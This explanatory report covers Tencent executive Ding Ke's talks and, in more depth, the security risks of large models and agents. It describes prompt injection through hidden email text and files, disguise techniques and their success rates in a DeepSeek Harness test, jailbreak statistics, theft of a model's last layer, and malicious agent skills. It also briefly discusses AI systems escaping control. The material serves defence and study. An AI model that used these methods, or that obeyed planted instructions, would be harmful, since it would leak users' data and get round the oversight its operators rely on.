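# Ding Ke on the Security Risks of Large Models

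## Ding Ke's public record, from cloud security to large models

Ding Ke (丁珂) is a technology executive who has spoken for the security business of Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat. Ding was a vice-president of Tencent in September 2020 and by September 2023 was also president of Tencent Security, which protects Tencent's own services and sells protection to other organisations. Ding spoke in 2020 about the cloud, where organisations rent computing in a provider's data centres instead of running it on their own machines, and in 2023 about large models.

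A large model is an AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained on more than two trillion tokens (fragments of text) when the company opened it to business customers in September 2023. These figures come from *腾讯全球数字生态大会* ("Tencent Global Digital Ecosystem Summit"), Leifeng Net's running file of conference news.

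An agent is a large model connected to tools, so it can run code, send messages or change files as well as answer. In *大模型智能体的行为安全探索*, a set of slides on the behavioural safety of agents, Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University compares a model without tools to a brain in a vat, good at understanding and writing but cut off from the physical world. Zhang defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, plans, decides and uses tools, and gives examples that operate software, write it, or help to synthesise drugs. This matters for security because a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent can delete a file without waiting for anyone. Researchers now often study the safety of large models and agents together, as Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) did in their survey *Safety at Scale*, which they had revised five times by April 2026.

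The security risks of large models fall roughly into data leakage, prompt attacks, harmful outputs, model theft, and exposure through supply chains and infrastructure. This grouping is for convenience, and Ding is not on record as proposing it.

Ding's documented record consists of three appearances, two on consecutive days in September 2020 and one in September 2023. Only the last concerned large models, and the only record of it is a headline and a one-sentence summary. No dated report after 2023 confirms that Ding still holds either post. In June 2025 Tencent promoted another executive, Wang Huixing, to vice-president with responsibility for several cloud departments and for Tencent Cloud Security, according to Leifeng Net's *Wang Huixing officially promoted to Vice President of Tencent* (2025). This does not establish that Wang replaced Ding, because the announcement did not mention Ding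 and Tencent Cloud Security may not be the same unit as the Tencent Security that Ding led.

### The cloud talks of September 2020

On 10 September 2020 Ding spoke at the Future Economy Summit, part of Tencent's annual Global Digital Ecosystem Summit. Ding compared security to the chassis of a smart car. The car was the "industrial internet", Tencent's name for the use of internet technology by businesses and public bodies, and the road was "new infrastructure", the Chinese government's term for building such things as 5G networks and data centres. Ding also argued that the focus of security had shifted as cloud infrastructure spread, that the cloud had become the main battleground, and that moving to the cloud was the "best answer" to the security problems of the digital age. Huanqiu's *腾讯副总裁丁珂:云安全已成为安全主战场* (2020), a short news item, reports the talk.

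Everything else in a car is mounted on the chassis, so the image implies that an organisation should design security in from the start rather than add it later, as a manufacturer might add an alarm. Dowson Tong (汤道生), who ran Tencent's cloud and industry business, made a similar point at the same summit, calling security the "base" of industrial digitalisation. Tong said every organisation needed a security system that focused on defending data, with safeguards at each step data passed through.

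Ding's claims that attackers are concentrating in the cloud and that moving there is the best answer seem at odds. Ding connected them the next day, 11 September, by saying that the cloud's security problems called for the cloud's methods. The occasion was the CSS Internet Security Leaders Summit, which Tencent had merged with its own summit that year. Communications World's *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场* (2020) describes how this works. The provider builds defences into its platform, customers switch them on instead of buying and installing equipment, and the defences grow or shrink with the customer's traffic. Customers pay for what they use. Ding's three aims for the approach were that firms should be able to afford security, be able to operate it, and feel at ease relying on it.

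Tencent's main example was its video-conferencing service, Tencent Meeting. During the pandemic, the service passed ten million daily users within two months of its launch. Tencent added more than 100,000 cloud servers in eight days and released more than 20 versions in 100 days. If protection had not kept pace, the service would have been unprotected. The second example was mini-programs, the small applications that run inside a larger app such as WeChat. Developers had to finish some of them in one to three days, including government ones that held a lot of personal information, and Tencent offered defences that customers could deploy in the cloud in a few steps.

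These examples give decent support to one part of Ding's argument. A team with three days to release an application will not design its own security system in that time, and ready-made protection is probably better than what it would otherwise have. But the examples do not show that the cloud is the safest place for organisations in general. Tencent offered no comparison with similar firms that had kept their systems in-house. Tencent Meeting's growth was itself a product of the cloud, so that example shows cloud methods solving a problem of cloud scale. Moving data to a provider also replaces some kinds of exposure with others, since one flaw in a shared platform can affect many customers at once.

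Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who joined Ding in a discussion at the same event, raised a version of this last worry. Fang thought that cloud computing and similar technologies could improve life and help the economy, but warned that pooling data through cloud and big-data systems could create privacy risks, and that connecting factories to 5G could expose previously closed production lines. Fang wanted defences in place before the new technology spread. Ding was also arguing for building security in early, but Fang's account is in tension with "best answer", because it treats the move to connected systems as a source of some of the danger.

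Neither report of the 2020 talks mentions Ding discussing AI. That is a little surprising, because Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had presented AI as a security problem two years before. Ma told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018 that the growing use of AI called for a change in traditional security methods (Xu, 2018, *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*). He said that people in China had used AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly, and that AI could help fraudsters choose their targets more precisely.

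In Ma's examples, attackers use AI against ordinary computers and ordinary people. The worry about large models is mostly that the model itself will be attacked, since it may hold secrets that an outsider wants or follow instructions that an outsider has planted. A firm could take all of Ma's advice and learn to detect every AI-written fraud without having thought about how to protect its own model, though in 2018 few firms had a model worth protecting.

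### Large models enter the record in 2023

That had changed by the time of Ding's next documented talk. Tencent launched Hunyuan at its 2023 summit in Shenzhen. Tencent's *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (2023) describes a service through which customers could take Hunyuan from the company's public cloud and use their proprietary data to train a version that suited their business. Others could choose from more than 50 ready-made models for 20 industries. Tong presented protecting privacy and proprietary data as the most important practical need that the company's approach had to meet.

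Ding's keynote at the summit on 8 September 2023 dealt with the opportunities and security challenges that large models brought to the industrial internet. The remedy in the headline was to "rebuild the security measurement system" for an age of intelligent machines. Leifeng Net published a second item that day on Tencent Security's first proposal of such a system. According to that item, firms urgently needed to rebuild their security for the new era and develop a "digital security immunity" that was more flexible, elastic and extensible.

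The two phrases are related, though only the first is linked to Ding by name. A security measurement system helps an organisation assess how well protected it is, including which assets it has, which defences cover them and how quickly it notices an intrusion. "Immunity" suggests a defence that learns to deal with unfamiliar attacks, as a body does with infections, rather than only blocking known ones. The metaphor is reasonable for a technology whose weaknesses people were still discovering, but it doesn't specify what a security manager should count. Counting is also harder for large models than it was for older software, where a manager could at least list the known flaws and check off the repairs. A model can respond badly to one wording of a request and well to another, so its security has to be measured by something like a rate of failure over many attempts, and that rate depends on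 who is trying and how hard.

This talk shows only that Ding thought large models brought security challenges to business and that firms therefore needed to rebuild the way they measured their security. Ding may well have discussed particular attacks there, but no dated report links Ding to a view on any of them.

The main change from the 2020 talks is in what firms had to secure, which was their move to rented computing in 2020 and the models they were starting to run in 2023. The proposed remedy also changed, from putting systems in the cloud to measuring security differently. Much of the argument stayed the same. In both years, it held that a new technology had outrun the old defences and that firms needed a new security system to catch up. Elasticity, a selling point of Tencent's cloud defences in 2020, also returned in 2023 as a feature of digital immunity.

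Qiu Yuepeng, the president of Tencent Cloud, told the 2023 summit that the cloud was the best carrier for large models. If so, a customer who wanted a model trained on its own records would probably have to put those records on a provider's machines, and the question Fang raised in 2020 about pooled data would arise again and be more pressing.

Other Tencent executives also spoke about AI in these years, but their remarks are not evidence of Ding's views. Tong, for instance, gave Tencent's keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023. *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (Tong, 2023) focuses on the value of industry-specific models and mentions security among the fields in which AI had passed milestones over the previous five years.

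### From model security to agent security

Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of Tencent Group and its editor-in-chief, gave the fullest recent statement of Tencent's approach. Zhu spoke on 15 September 2026 at a forum on AI security governance in Jinan, part of China's national cybersecurity week. Zhu's main point, which is also the headline of Zhao Guangli's (2026) *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, was that the stronger a model's abilities, the heavier the responsibility for security.

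Zhu began with the model, describing a different defence for each stage of its life cycle. During training, Tencent keeps its computing resources in isolated zones so that data from different processes cannot mix and neither training data nor model files leak out. Once in service, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area sealed off by the hardware so that other software on the machine cannot read or alter what the model is processing. When people use the model, a firewall built for large models checks inputs and outputs for prompt injection (text that the model reads as data but takes as an instruction), attempts to misuse computing power, and requests that exceed their permissions. Separate systems filter harmful content.

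Tencent added three further security layers for agents. The first is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can do and blocks abnormal operations as they happen. The second is permission control, in which Tencent authorises each of an agent's tools individually and records every operation, partly to prevent failures such as storing passwords and access keys in readable text. The third is a risk check on skills, the add-on packages that give an agent instructions or code for a particular task. Tencent's security staff and the outside firms that supply the skills carry out this check together.

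This is much more specific than anything on record from Ding. The extra layers are needed because an agent takes actions. A firewall that checks a chatbot's answers can stop a bad one before the user sees it. With an agent, the harm may lie in a sequence of actions that each look harmless, such as opening a file, copying a line from it and sending a message. The defender therefore has to control what the agent can access and keep a record of its actions for later inspection. Zhu's four requirements are that an organisation should be able to see its agents, control them, trust them and trace what they did. The first is close to the measurement problem of 2023, since Zhu explained it as knowing which assets one has.

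Zhu's speech is still a company's description of its own defences. Zhao's report of it gives no figures for how many injected instructions the firewall catches or how often an agent has got past its limits. The design looks sensible, but only tests by people trying to break it would show how well it works.

### Loss of control and the seller's interest

Zhu and Ding both speak as security professionals, and security work usually starts from an adversary, such as a thief, a fraudster, or someone who has tampered with a careless supplier's code. Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference raised a different concern, loss of control, in which people may become unable to direct or stop an AI system. This could happen without an outside attacker, because of the way the system had learned to pursue its task.

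In practice the two concerns overlap considerably. A sandbox limits an agent whether a hostile message or its own training has misled it, and a log of its actions is useful in either case. The concerns differ in how much one can rely on these measures. A security team usually assumes that the system it is defending won't look for ways around the defences. Someone worried about loss of control can't assume that, particularly as systems become more capable, and would want evidence of how the model behaves when it has a chance to escape. Zhu's insistence that responsibility grows with capability is at least compatible with this view, though the measures Zhu listed are mostly those of conventional security.

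These short reports don't mention the concern about control, but that is very weak evidence that Ding rejects it. The 2020 talks were about cloud computing, and a one-sentence summary of the 2023 keynote leaves out nearly everything Ding said.

Tencent's commercial interest is easier to document. The company released a line of cloud security products at the 2020 event where Ding recommended cloud methods. In 2023 it was selling access to models at the summit where Ding described their security challenges. Zhu's four requirements in 2026 led directly to a list of Tencent products, including the firewall, a security centre for agents and a gateway for their traffic. Tencent gains if customers buy its models, and also if they worry enough about those models to pay for protection.

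Tencent's commercial interest doesn't make the warnings false. A company that runs services for more than a billion people sees a lot of attacks, and it would have reason to worry about them even if it sold no security products. But that experience doesn't prove the warnings, and the commercial interest is probably a stronger reason to doubt some claims than others. Outsiders can check whether large models bring new security problems, and many people with nothing to sell have looked into it. The claim that the best answer is to move to the cloud, or to install a particular set of components, is much closer to a sales pitch, and a buyer should want independent evidence before accepting it.

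## Data leakage, prompt attacks and harmful outputs

Ding's only recorded comment on data leakage, prompt attacks or harmful outputs is the general warning of 2023. The evidence on how they work comes from others, including Tencent's own researchers. The three risks often occur together, as when a prompt attack causes a data leak, but each has its own causes.

### Data leakage

Data can leak without an attacker, most simply when an employee pastes a draft contract into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The provider then holds a copy, usually in a saved conversation, and may train later models on it if its terms allow. Saved conversations can also leak. In *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, the security company NSFOCUS counted five major breaches involving large models in January and February 2025. The leaked material included chat histories, access keys and login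 details.

A company has to apply controls before the text leaves its systems. It can give staff an approved service whose contract rules out training on customers' data, or install software that masks names and account numbers as people paste them. Masking works well for personal details but does little for a contract whose price is secret, because a summary without the price is not much use.

Data can also leak from the model's own training. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models*, explain that a model may memorise personal details, an organisation's private data or copyrighted text, and then reproduce them in an answer. This follows from how such models learn. A language model treats the probability of a sentence as a product, in which each word's probability depends on the words before it:

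P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the sentences in its data. For ordinary prose, the model can do this by learning grammar and common facts. A person's phone number can't be predicted that way, so the model can only make it more probable by, in effect, memorizing it. Someone who later types the words that came before the number in the training data may get the number back.

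Masking what users type can't protect data the model has already been trained on. The developer has to remove personal details and repeated passages before training, or train with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no single record affects the result much. In its basic form, it guarantees that including one person's record makes no outcome of training more than e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the developer chooses. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.11. Smaller values of ε protect people better but usually make the model less accurate. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a secret that appears in hundreds of records gets much less protection.

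Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, recommend this kind of training for sensitive material such as health records, and standard masking for ordinary personal data. Fang Binxing, who shared a stage with Ding in 2020, is a co-author. The team scored risks from 1 to 9 on five measures and combined the scores into impact (0.6 × damage + 0.4 × users affected) and likelihood (0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × ease of exploitation + 0.2 × ease of discovery). Privacy leaks were rated damaging but unlikely, because they tend to occur at random and are hard to trigger on purpose. The scores are expert judgements informed by 523 cases, so they don't measure how often models leak in practice.

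"Unlikely" seems right for leaks of memorised data but not for leaks from a badly configured company assistant. Such an assistant searches the firm's files for passages that match a question and gives them to the model to write an answer. If the search runs under an account that can open every file, an intern who asks about pay may receive figures from the directors' salary sheet, and can get them again by repeating the question. NSFOCUS's *Prompt Injection* similarly warns that careless permission settings between models and connected applications can expose one user's data to another.

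The right control here is to run each search with the access rights of the person asking, so that passages that person may not see never reach the model. Instructing the model to keep the salary sheet secret is much weaker, because the figures would still be in its input and a prompt attack might extract them.

### Prompt attacks

A large model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and any document the user wants summarised as one sequence of text fragments, and it has learned to follow instructions that appear in that sequence. Jiang and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a customer's surname as a command.

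Large models have no equally firm separation. Developers insert markers to show where the user's turn begins or a document ends, and train the model to give the operator's rules priority. This helps, but the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they separate, and training only makes the right behaviour more likely. A cleaner format would not fully solve the problem either, because a useful assistant has to act on some of the requests in emails and must therefore work out who has the authority to ask for what.

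In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the user asks the model to read, so the user is often the victim. Jiang and colleagues note that the two overlap, since planted text can contain a jailbreak. They also recount Alexander Wei and colleagues' explanation of why jailbreaks work. One cause is that training for helpfulness and training for refusal can conflict, and an attacker can phrase a request so that the model helps instead of refusing. Another is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can understand, so safeguards are weak for unusual formats.

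Zhuque Lab, the AI security research laboratory that Tencent founded in 2019, warned in *A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026) that a firm may test its protection against jailbreaks and still miss prompt injection through outside content.

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks the company's AI assistant to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. One email contains an instruction in characters that don't show on the buyer's screen. The software that extracts the email's text picks up these characters and passes them to the model with the rest. The model follows the hidden instruction as part of its task. It searches the firm's files for the prices that rival suppliers charge, emails them to an outside address, and gives the buyer a normal summary.

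The same hidden sentence can do minor or serious damage, depending largely on the assistant's permissions. If the assistant can read only the current email, the attacker might get it to write a false summary, perhaps one that leaves out a price rise. If it can also search company files, it can include other people's secrets in its answer. If it can send email, it can send those secrets out without anyone's approval, and if it can change a supplier's bank details, the firm may pay a thief.

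Data can still leak after a firm removes the email tool. Trend Micro's *連結陷阱* ("Link Trap") describes an injection that can leak data even when the AI has no outward connection. The model writes the data into the address of a link, and the user sends it to the attacker by clicking. A firm can block this by removing unfamiliar links from answers, though this is somewhat less convenient.

### The DeepSeek Harness test

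Tencent's Zhuque Lab measured this chain of events in an experiment on DeepSeek Harness, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's open-source software for connecting a model to tools. According to the lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026), it gave its simulated attacker 35 goals. For 32 of them, the agent had to use a sensitive tool, for example to send an email, transfer money or run a command. The other three only required the agent to comply with the attacker in its answer, which the lab checked with a planted marker.

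The lab hid each of 35 goals in 16 kinds of content, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets and chat messages. It presented each kind both as plain text and as a real file that software had to open, which made 1,120 cases. It ran every case 13 times, once with the instruction stated plainly and once with each of 12 disguises, for a total of 14,560 runs. The agent used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its sensitive tools were dummies that only recorded the attempt. The lab judged each run with fixed rules and, separately, with a language model that read the whole record.

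The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs when scored by the rules and 5.3% when scored by the model judge. By the judge's scores, it succeeded in 35.7% of runs with marker goals but only 2.5% of runs with tool goals, or about 330 completed actions in some 13,300 runs. A test that only checked whether the model repeats planted text would greatly overstate the danger to a firm's money and files.

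Even so, a 2.5% success rate is worrying when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 100 hostile emails had an independent 2.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that, but an attacker could also raise it by switching to methods that work.

The methods did differ a lot. The best disguise presented the extra action as the last step of a job already under way. By the model judge it succeeded in 17.0% of plain-text runs, against 5.7% for the undisguised instruction. In one run the agent had to summarise quarterly updates from web pages, and went on to run a command on a test folder because a page described this as the follow-up step. Splitting the instruction into pieces did worse than not disguising it at all, at 3.4%. The kind of content mattered as well, as these success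 rates under the fixed rules show:

| Where the instruction was hidden | Plain text | Real file |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% |

The row for invisible characters is the most useful to a defender. A team that tested only plain text would have found no problem with them, but the same attack worked about a quarter of the time when the characters were hidden in files. The software that opens a file determines what text the model receives, so a firm has to test that software too.

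These rates may not reflect the general risk of using agents. The lab ran the tests without extra protection, on software that DeepSeek labels a preview for developers. Hyrax, a software vendor, points out that the behaviour of DeepSeek Harness depends on which plug-ins a developer has installed, so another firm's setup could do better or worse. The rates also count every run, including any in which the planted text never reached the model. There is also little to compare them with, as *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes systematic tests of recent Chinese models as still limited.

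Zhuque Lab also had a new feature to promote in A.I.G, its open-source testing tool. It used the feature to run the experiment and said it would release it the following month. But it published anonymised code and data, so others can check the work. Ding called in 2023 for security measurement, which would need failure rates roughly like these, though nothing connects Ding to the test.

The lab's main recommendation is to authorise risky actions separately from the model's decision to take them. DeepSeek Harness already has a checkpoint that can refuse a tool call, and no later component can overrule the refusal. In the supplier example, such a check would verify that the buyer had approved sending price files to an outside address. This is probably a better defence than trying to recognise every malicious email, because it doesn't depend on detecting the hidden sentence.

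### Harmful outputs

A model can produce a harmful answer without any attack. Jia and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot about the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Of its 500 answers, 54% agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious injury or death. Catching such errors requires checking the answers against reliable medical sources, because neither the questions nor the tone of the answers would look suspicious.

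People can also misuse large models deliberately. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's R1 model, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics tested 38 Chinese and foreign models with 313 high-risk science and technology questions, according to Shen Chunlei in *China Science Daily*.

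The models complied with 7.6% of direct requests. Placing the request in an invented scenario raised the rate to 51.3%, and adding worked examples to the scenario raised it to 53.8%, the highest in the test. With this combination, 21 of the 38 models refused less than half the time. An emotional appeal succeeded 30.7% of the time, but adding examples lowered the rate to 26.5%, so combining techniques does not always help the attacker.

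The gap between 7.6% and 53.8% suggests that many models had learned to recognise the typical form of a dangerous request better than the danger itself. The testers also graded the answers against a library of scientific papers and reference entries. Of the answers the models gave, 55.1% were both highly reliable and highly open to misuse, which is a harmful combination because accuracy makes an answer to a malicious request more dangerous.

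Operators add filters because the model's own refusals fail this often. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. According to Zhao's account of Zhu Dianjun's speech, Tencent's application firewall checks both requests and answers. The simplest filters compare text with a list of forbidden words. Others use a second model to score how harmful the meaning seems, and block anything above a threshold the operator sets. Jia and colleagues consider keyword rules adequate for low-risk internal tools, but want public services to use filters that analyse meaning.

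Word lists catch known jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues explain that filters can also catch many machine-generated ones, because these often contain strings of words that no person would write. Newer methods generate fluent text that gets past this check. A filter that judges meaning is harder to evade, but attackers can try the same disguises on it that they use on the model it protects.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its input filter catches 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 900 harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve blocked requests is harmful. A stricter threshold would catch more of the remaining 100 but also block more ordinary questions from students and chemists.

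Adding an output filter that catches 80% of harmful answers would leave 20 a day getting through if the two filters fail independently, assuming for simplicity that the model refuses nothing. If the same disguises fool both filters, the number could be close to 100. An output filter has an advantage because a dangerous answer usually has to contain the dangerous information, however innocent the request looked. A patient user can weaken this advantage by spreading the question over several conversations, each with a harmless answer.

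Shen's report of the July test recommends building safety into the model's behaviour rather than relying on external keyword blocking, and continuing to retest as models and jailbreaks change. That is sensible for chatbots, but neither kind of content filter would do much about the supplier email, since a price list contains nothing objectionable.

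## Model theft, supply chains and infrastructure

Large models are valuable enough to steal, and they run mostly on software their owners didn't write. Ding has no recorded statements on model theft or AI supply chains, and Ding's closest comment on infrastructure is the 2020 advice to move to the cloud.

### Model theft

A thief can copy a model's files, reconstruct part of the model from its answers, or train another model on those answers (distillation).

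A thief who copies a model's files can run the model without the developer's filters, usage limits or logs, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Large files take longer to copy, which helps the defender. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in about 27 minutes. If the network limits the machines holding the model to sending ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes nearly two days, and a security team has a fair chance of noticing.

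Reconstructing a model from its answers is much harder, and nobody has done it for a whole commercial model. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of several commercial models just by sending queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's internal width. Its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 50,000 entries or more:

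z = W × g

Here g is the internal list, z is the list of scores, and W is the last layer, a table with one row per token and h columns.

The model computes all 50,000 scores from only h numbers, where h is its width. If h were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, so an attacker with two unrelated lists could write any third list as a combination of them. In general, h unrelated lists are enough to reproduce any other. The attacker therefore sends more than h different prompts, stacks the lists of scores into a matrix, and calculates its rank (the number of lists that aren't combinations of the others), which equals h. Rounding errors slightly distort the result, so the team used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. The sizes drop almost to zero after the h-th direction.

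The same calculation recovers W only up to multiplication by an invertible h × h matrix A. For any such A, (W × A) × (A⁻¹ × g) gives the same scores as W × g, so an attacker can't tell W from W × A.

Commercial services didn't return scores for every token. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise any token's score. The team raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until each token had appeared among the most likely, then corrected for the amount they had added. For under $20, they extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block or hinder the attack.

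The result mattered because a feature meant to help programmers had exposed exact numbers that the companies were keeping secret. It was still far from the theft of a whole chatbot, because the last layer is a small part of a big model and can't answer questions alone.

Distillation means collecting questions and answers from a strong model and training a weaker one to give similar answers. This can transfer a good deal of ability, though it doesn't recover any of the original model's weights. It is also a normal way to make small models. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model. Distillation becomes theft, or at least a breach of contract, when the owner of the stronger model has forbidden it.

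OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. In January 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included such answers on purpose.

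Both accounts could be partly true. Someone at DeepSeek could have collected answers that never went into R1. A model trained on the open web will resemble ChatGPT somewhat anyway, so a resemblance proves little. OpenAI hasn't published its account records, which would be much better evidence.

The defences in Zhu Dianjun's speech mostly protect the model files. Isolation keeps an intruder who has broken into an office computer from reaching the machines that store the model, but it is less effective against an employee with legitimate access. Encrypted hardware protects the model while it runs and, if it works as designed, keeps out even the administrators of a rented machine. Neither measure prevents distillation, which only requires the answers that the service sends to every customer.

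Query limits slow the collection of answers, but an attacker can get around them by using many accounts. At 1,000 questions a day, one account would need more than two years to collect 800,000 answers, while a thousand accounts would need less than a day. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A provider therefore has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, as well as limit each one. Withholding detailed scores protects against the attack on the last layer better than limiting queries does.

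Tencent Research Institute's January 2024 report on large-model safety and ethics also covers the protection of code, development environments and running environments. Tencent's Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab were among its co-authors, according to *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter (Jeffrey Ding is not Ding Ke). It makes sense to treat these protections together, because a thief who can't reach the finished model may still reach a programmer's laptop or a library the programmer installs.

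### How tampering travels along the supply chain

The AI supply chain is the outside code, models, data and add-ons that an AI product depends on. A tampered model file usually reaches a developer through a public repository. The developer's program then loads the file by rebuilding the objects stored in it. Pickle, a file format long common in the programming language Python, lets a file specify functions to run during loading, so an attacker can take over the developer's machine before the model is used. Newer formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but an attacker can still alter the numbers, for instance by training the model to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer may then build a product on the model and pass the fault on to every customer.

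When a programmer installs one code library, it often installs dozens of others that strangers maintain. If an attacker takes over one maintainer's account and publishes a malicious update, the next routine installation can bring it in. Firms can keep every library at an exact version and review changes before accepting them, but this also delays security fixes.

Skills reach agents most directly, because users install them directly and agents sometimes install them on their own. A skill may contain code, but it can also do harm through instructions in ordinary language that the agent follows. *ClawdPwned*, a study of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, warns that a malicious skill could collect credit card numbers, steal passwords for cryptocurrency wallets or manipulate social media.

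OpenClaw's official market for skills, ClawHub, opened in January 2026. Within weeks, attackers had distributed 1,184 malicious skills through it in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Many of the skills had names similar to those of popular tools. The attackers used written instructions in the skills to steal login keys for remote machines, and an embedded script to install a program that steals data. The skills were installed about 247,000 times, and the attackers took $2.3 million in cryptocurrency. These figures come from Tencent Zhuque Lab's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), which also describes the lab's findings on ClawHub after the market removed the malicious skills and added security checks.

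### The scan of 50,000 skills

In April 2026 Zhuque Lab ran its testing tool, A.I.G, on the nearly 50,000 skills then on ClawHub. The tool checks what a skill does, whether its risky actions add up to a complete attack, and whether its publisher behaves oddly. The lab counted 15,427 developers, but the 20 most productive had published 5,422 skills. One account had released 955 in three months, or 10.6 a day, which suggests they were generated automatically from templates. Three accounts with nearly identical names had 551 skills between them.

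The scan found 27,818 skills that requested network access. It also found 246,378 web addresses in the skills, pointing to 29,196 domains. Network access is harmless in a weather skill, but a skill that can also read files could send them elsewhere.

These counts mostly describe opportunities for attack. A prolific publisher may just be producing junk, and most of the addresses probably lead to documentation or ordinary services. The lab's percentages also imply different totals. Its 74.6% share for skills with network access implies a total of about 37,300 skills, while its 12.9% share for the top 20 publishers implies about 42,000. Out of 50,000, the shares would be about 56% and 11%. The lab may have left out skills with missing information, but the raw counts are safer to quote.

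The most instructive find was a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. It was presented as a tool for recovering the state of distributed systems, with professional documentation and permissions that suited that purpose. Its script of about 337 lines fetched data from a remote server, decoded it through any of 12 schemes, including Morse code, and loaded the result with pickle. Whoever controlled the server could therefore run any command on the user's machine, although the skill itself contained no malicious command for a scanner to find. The server had gone offline, so Tencent Zhuque Lab built a substitute to demonstrate the attack. The script was named "poc.py", and "poc" usually stands for "proof of concept", so this may have been a researcher's experiment.

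A skill's popularity doesn't show that it is safe either. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in. Its researchers published a fake Outlook connector and pushed it to the top of the rankings. Agents that chose their own tools preferred skills with many downloads, so they installed the connector without a person deciding to.

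Other evidence supports the lab's view that screening had not solved the problem. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the market had not blocked. Two of them installed programs that steal data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five is far fewer than 1,184, so the checks may well have stopped most crude attacks, but nobody knows how many better disguised skills Unit 42 missed.

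The scanners also often disagree. In May 2026 OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skills from three checks: ClawHub's own pattern matching, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Of the skills that at least one check flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026). Some disagreement is natural, since a malware scanner and a tool that reads instructions look for different things. But a firm that relies on one scanner will learn little about what the others would have caught.

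Running every scanner also produces false alarms. The lab and a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built a benchmark of 5,520 test cases, which includes benign skills. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 24% of the benign skills. At that rate, it would generate 12,000 false warnings in a market with 50,000 benign skills, and users would soon ignore them. NVIDIA's scanner raised fewer false alarms but missed more malicious skills than any other scanner in the comparison.

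Tencent Zhuque Lab recommends that ordinary users check the publisher, the permissions and any unfamiliar web addresses before installing a skill. It also suggests using a Tencent skill that checks other skills. The manual checks are sensible but would not have caught the recovery tool, whose permissions matched its stated purpose. As with prompt injection, limiting what the agent can access is the better safeguard.

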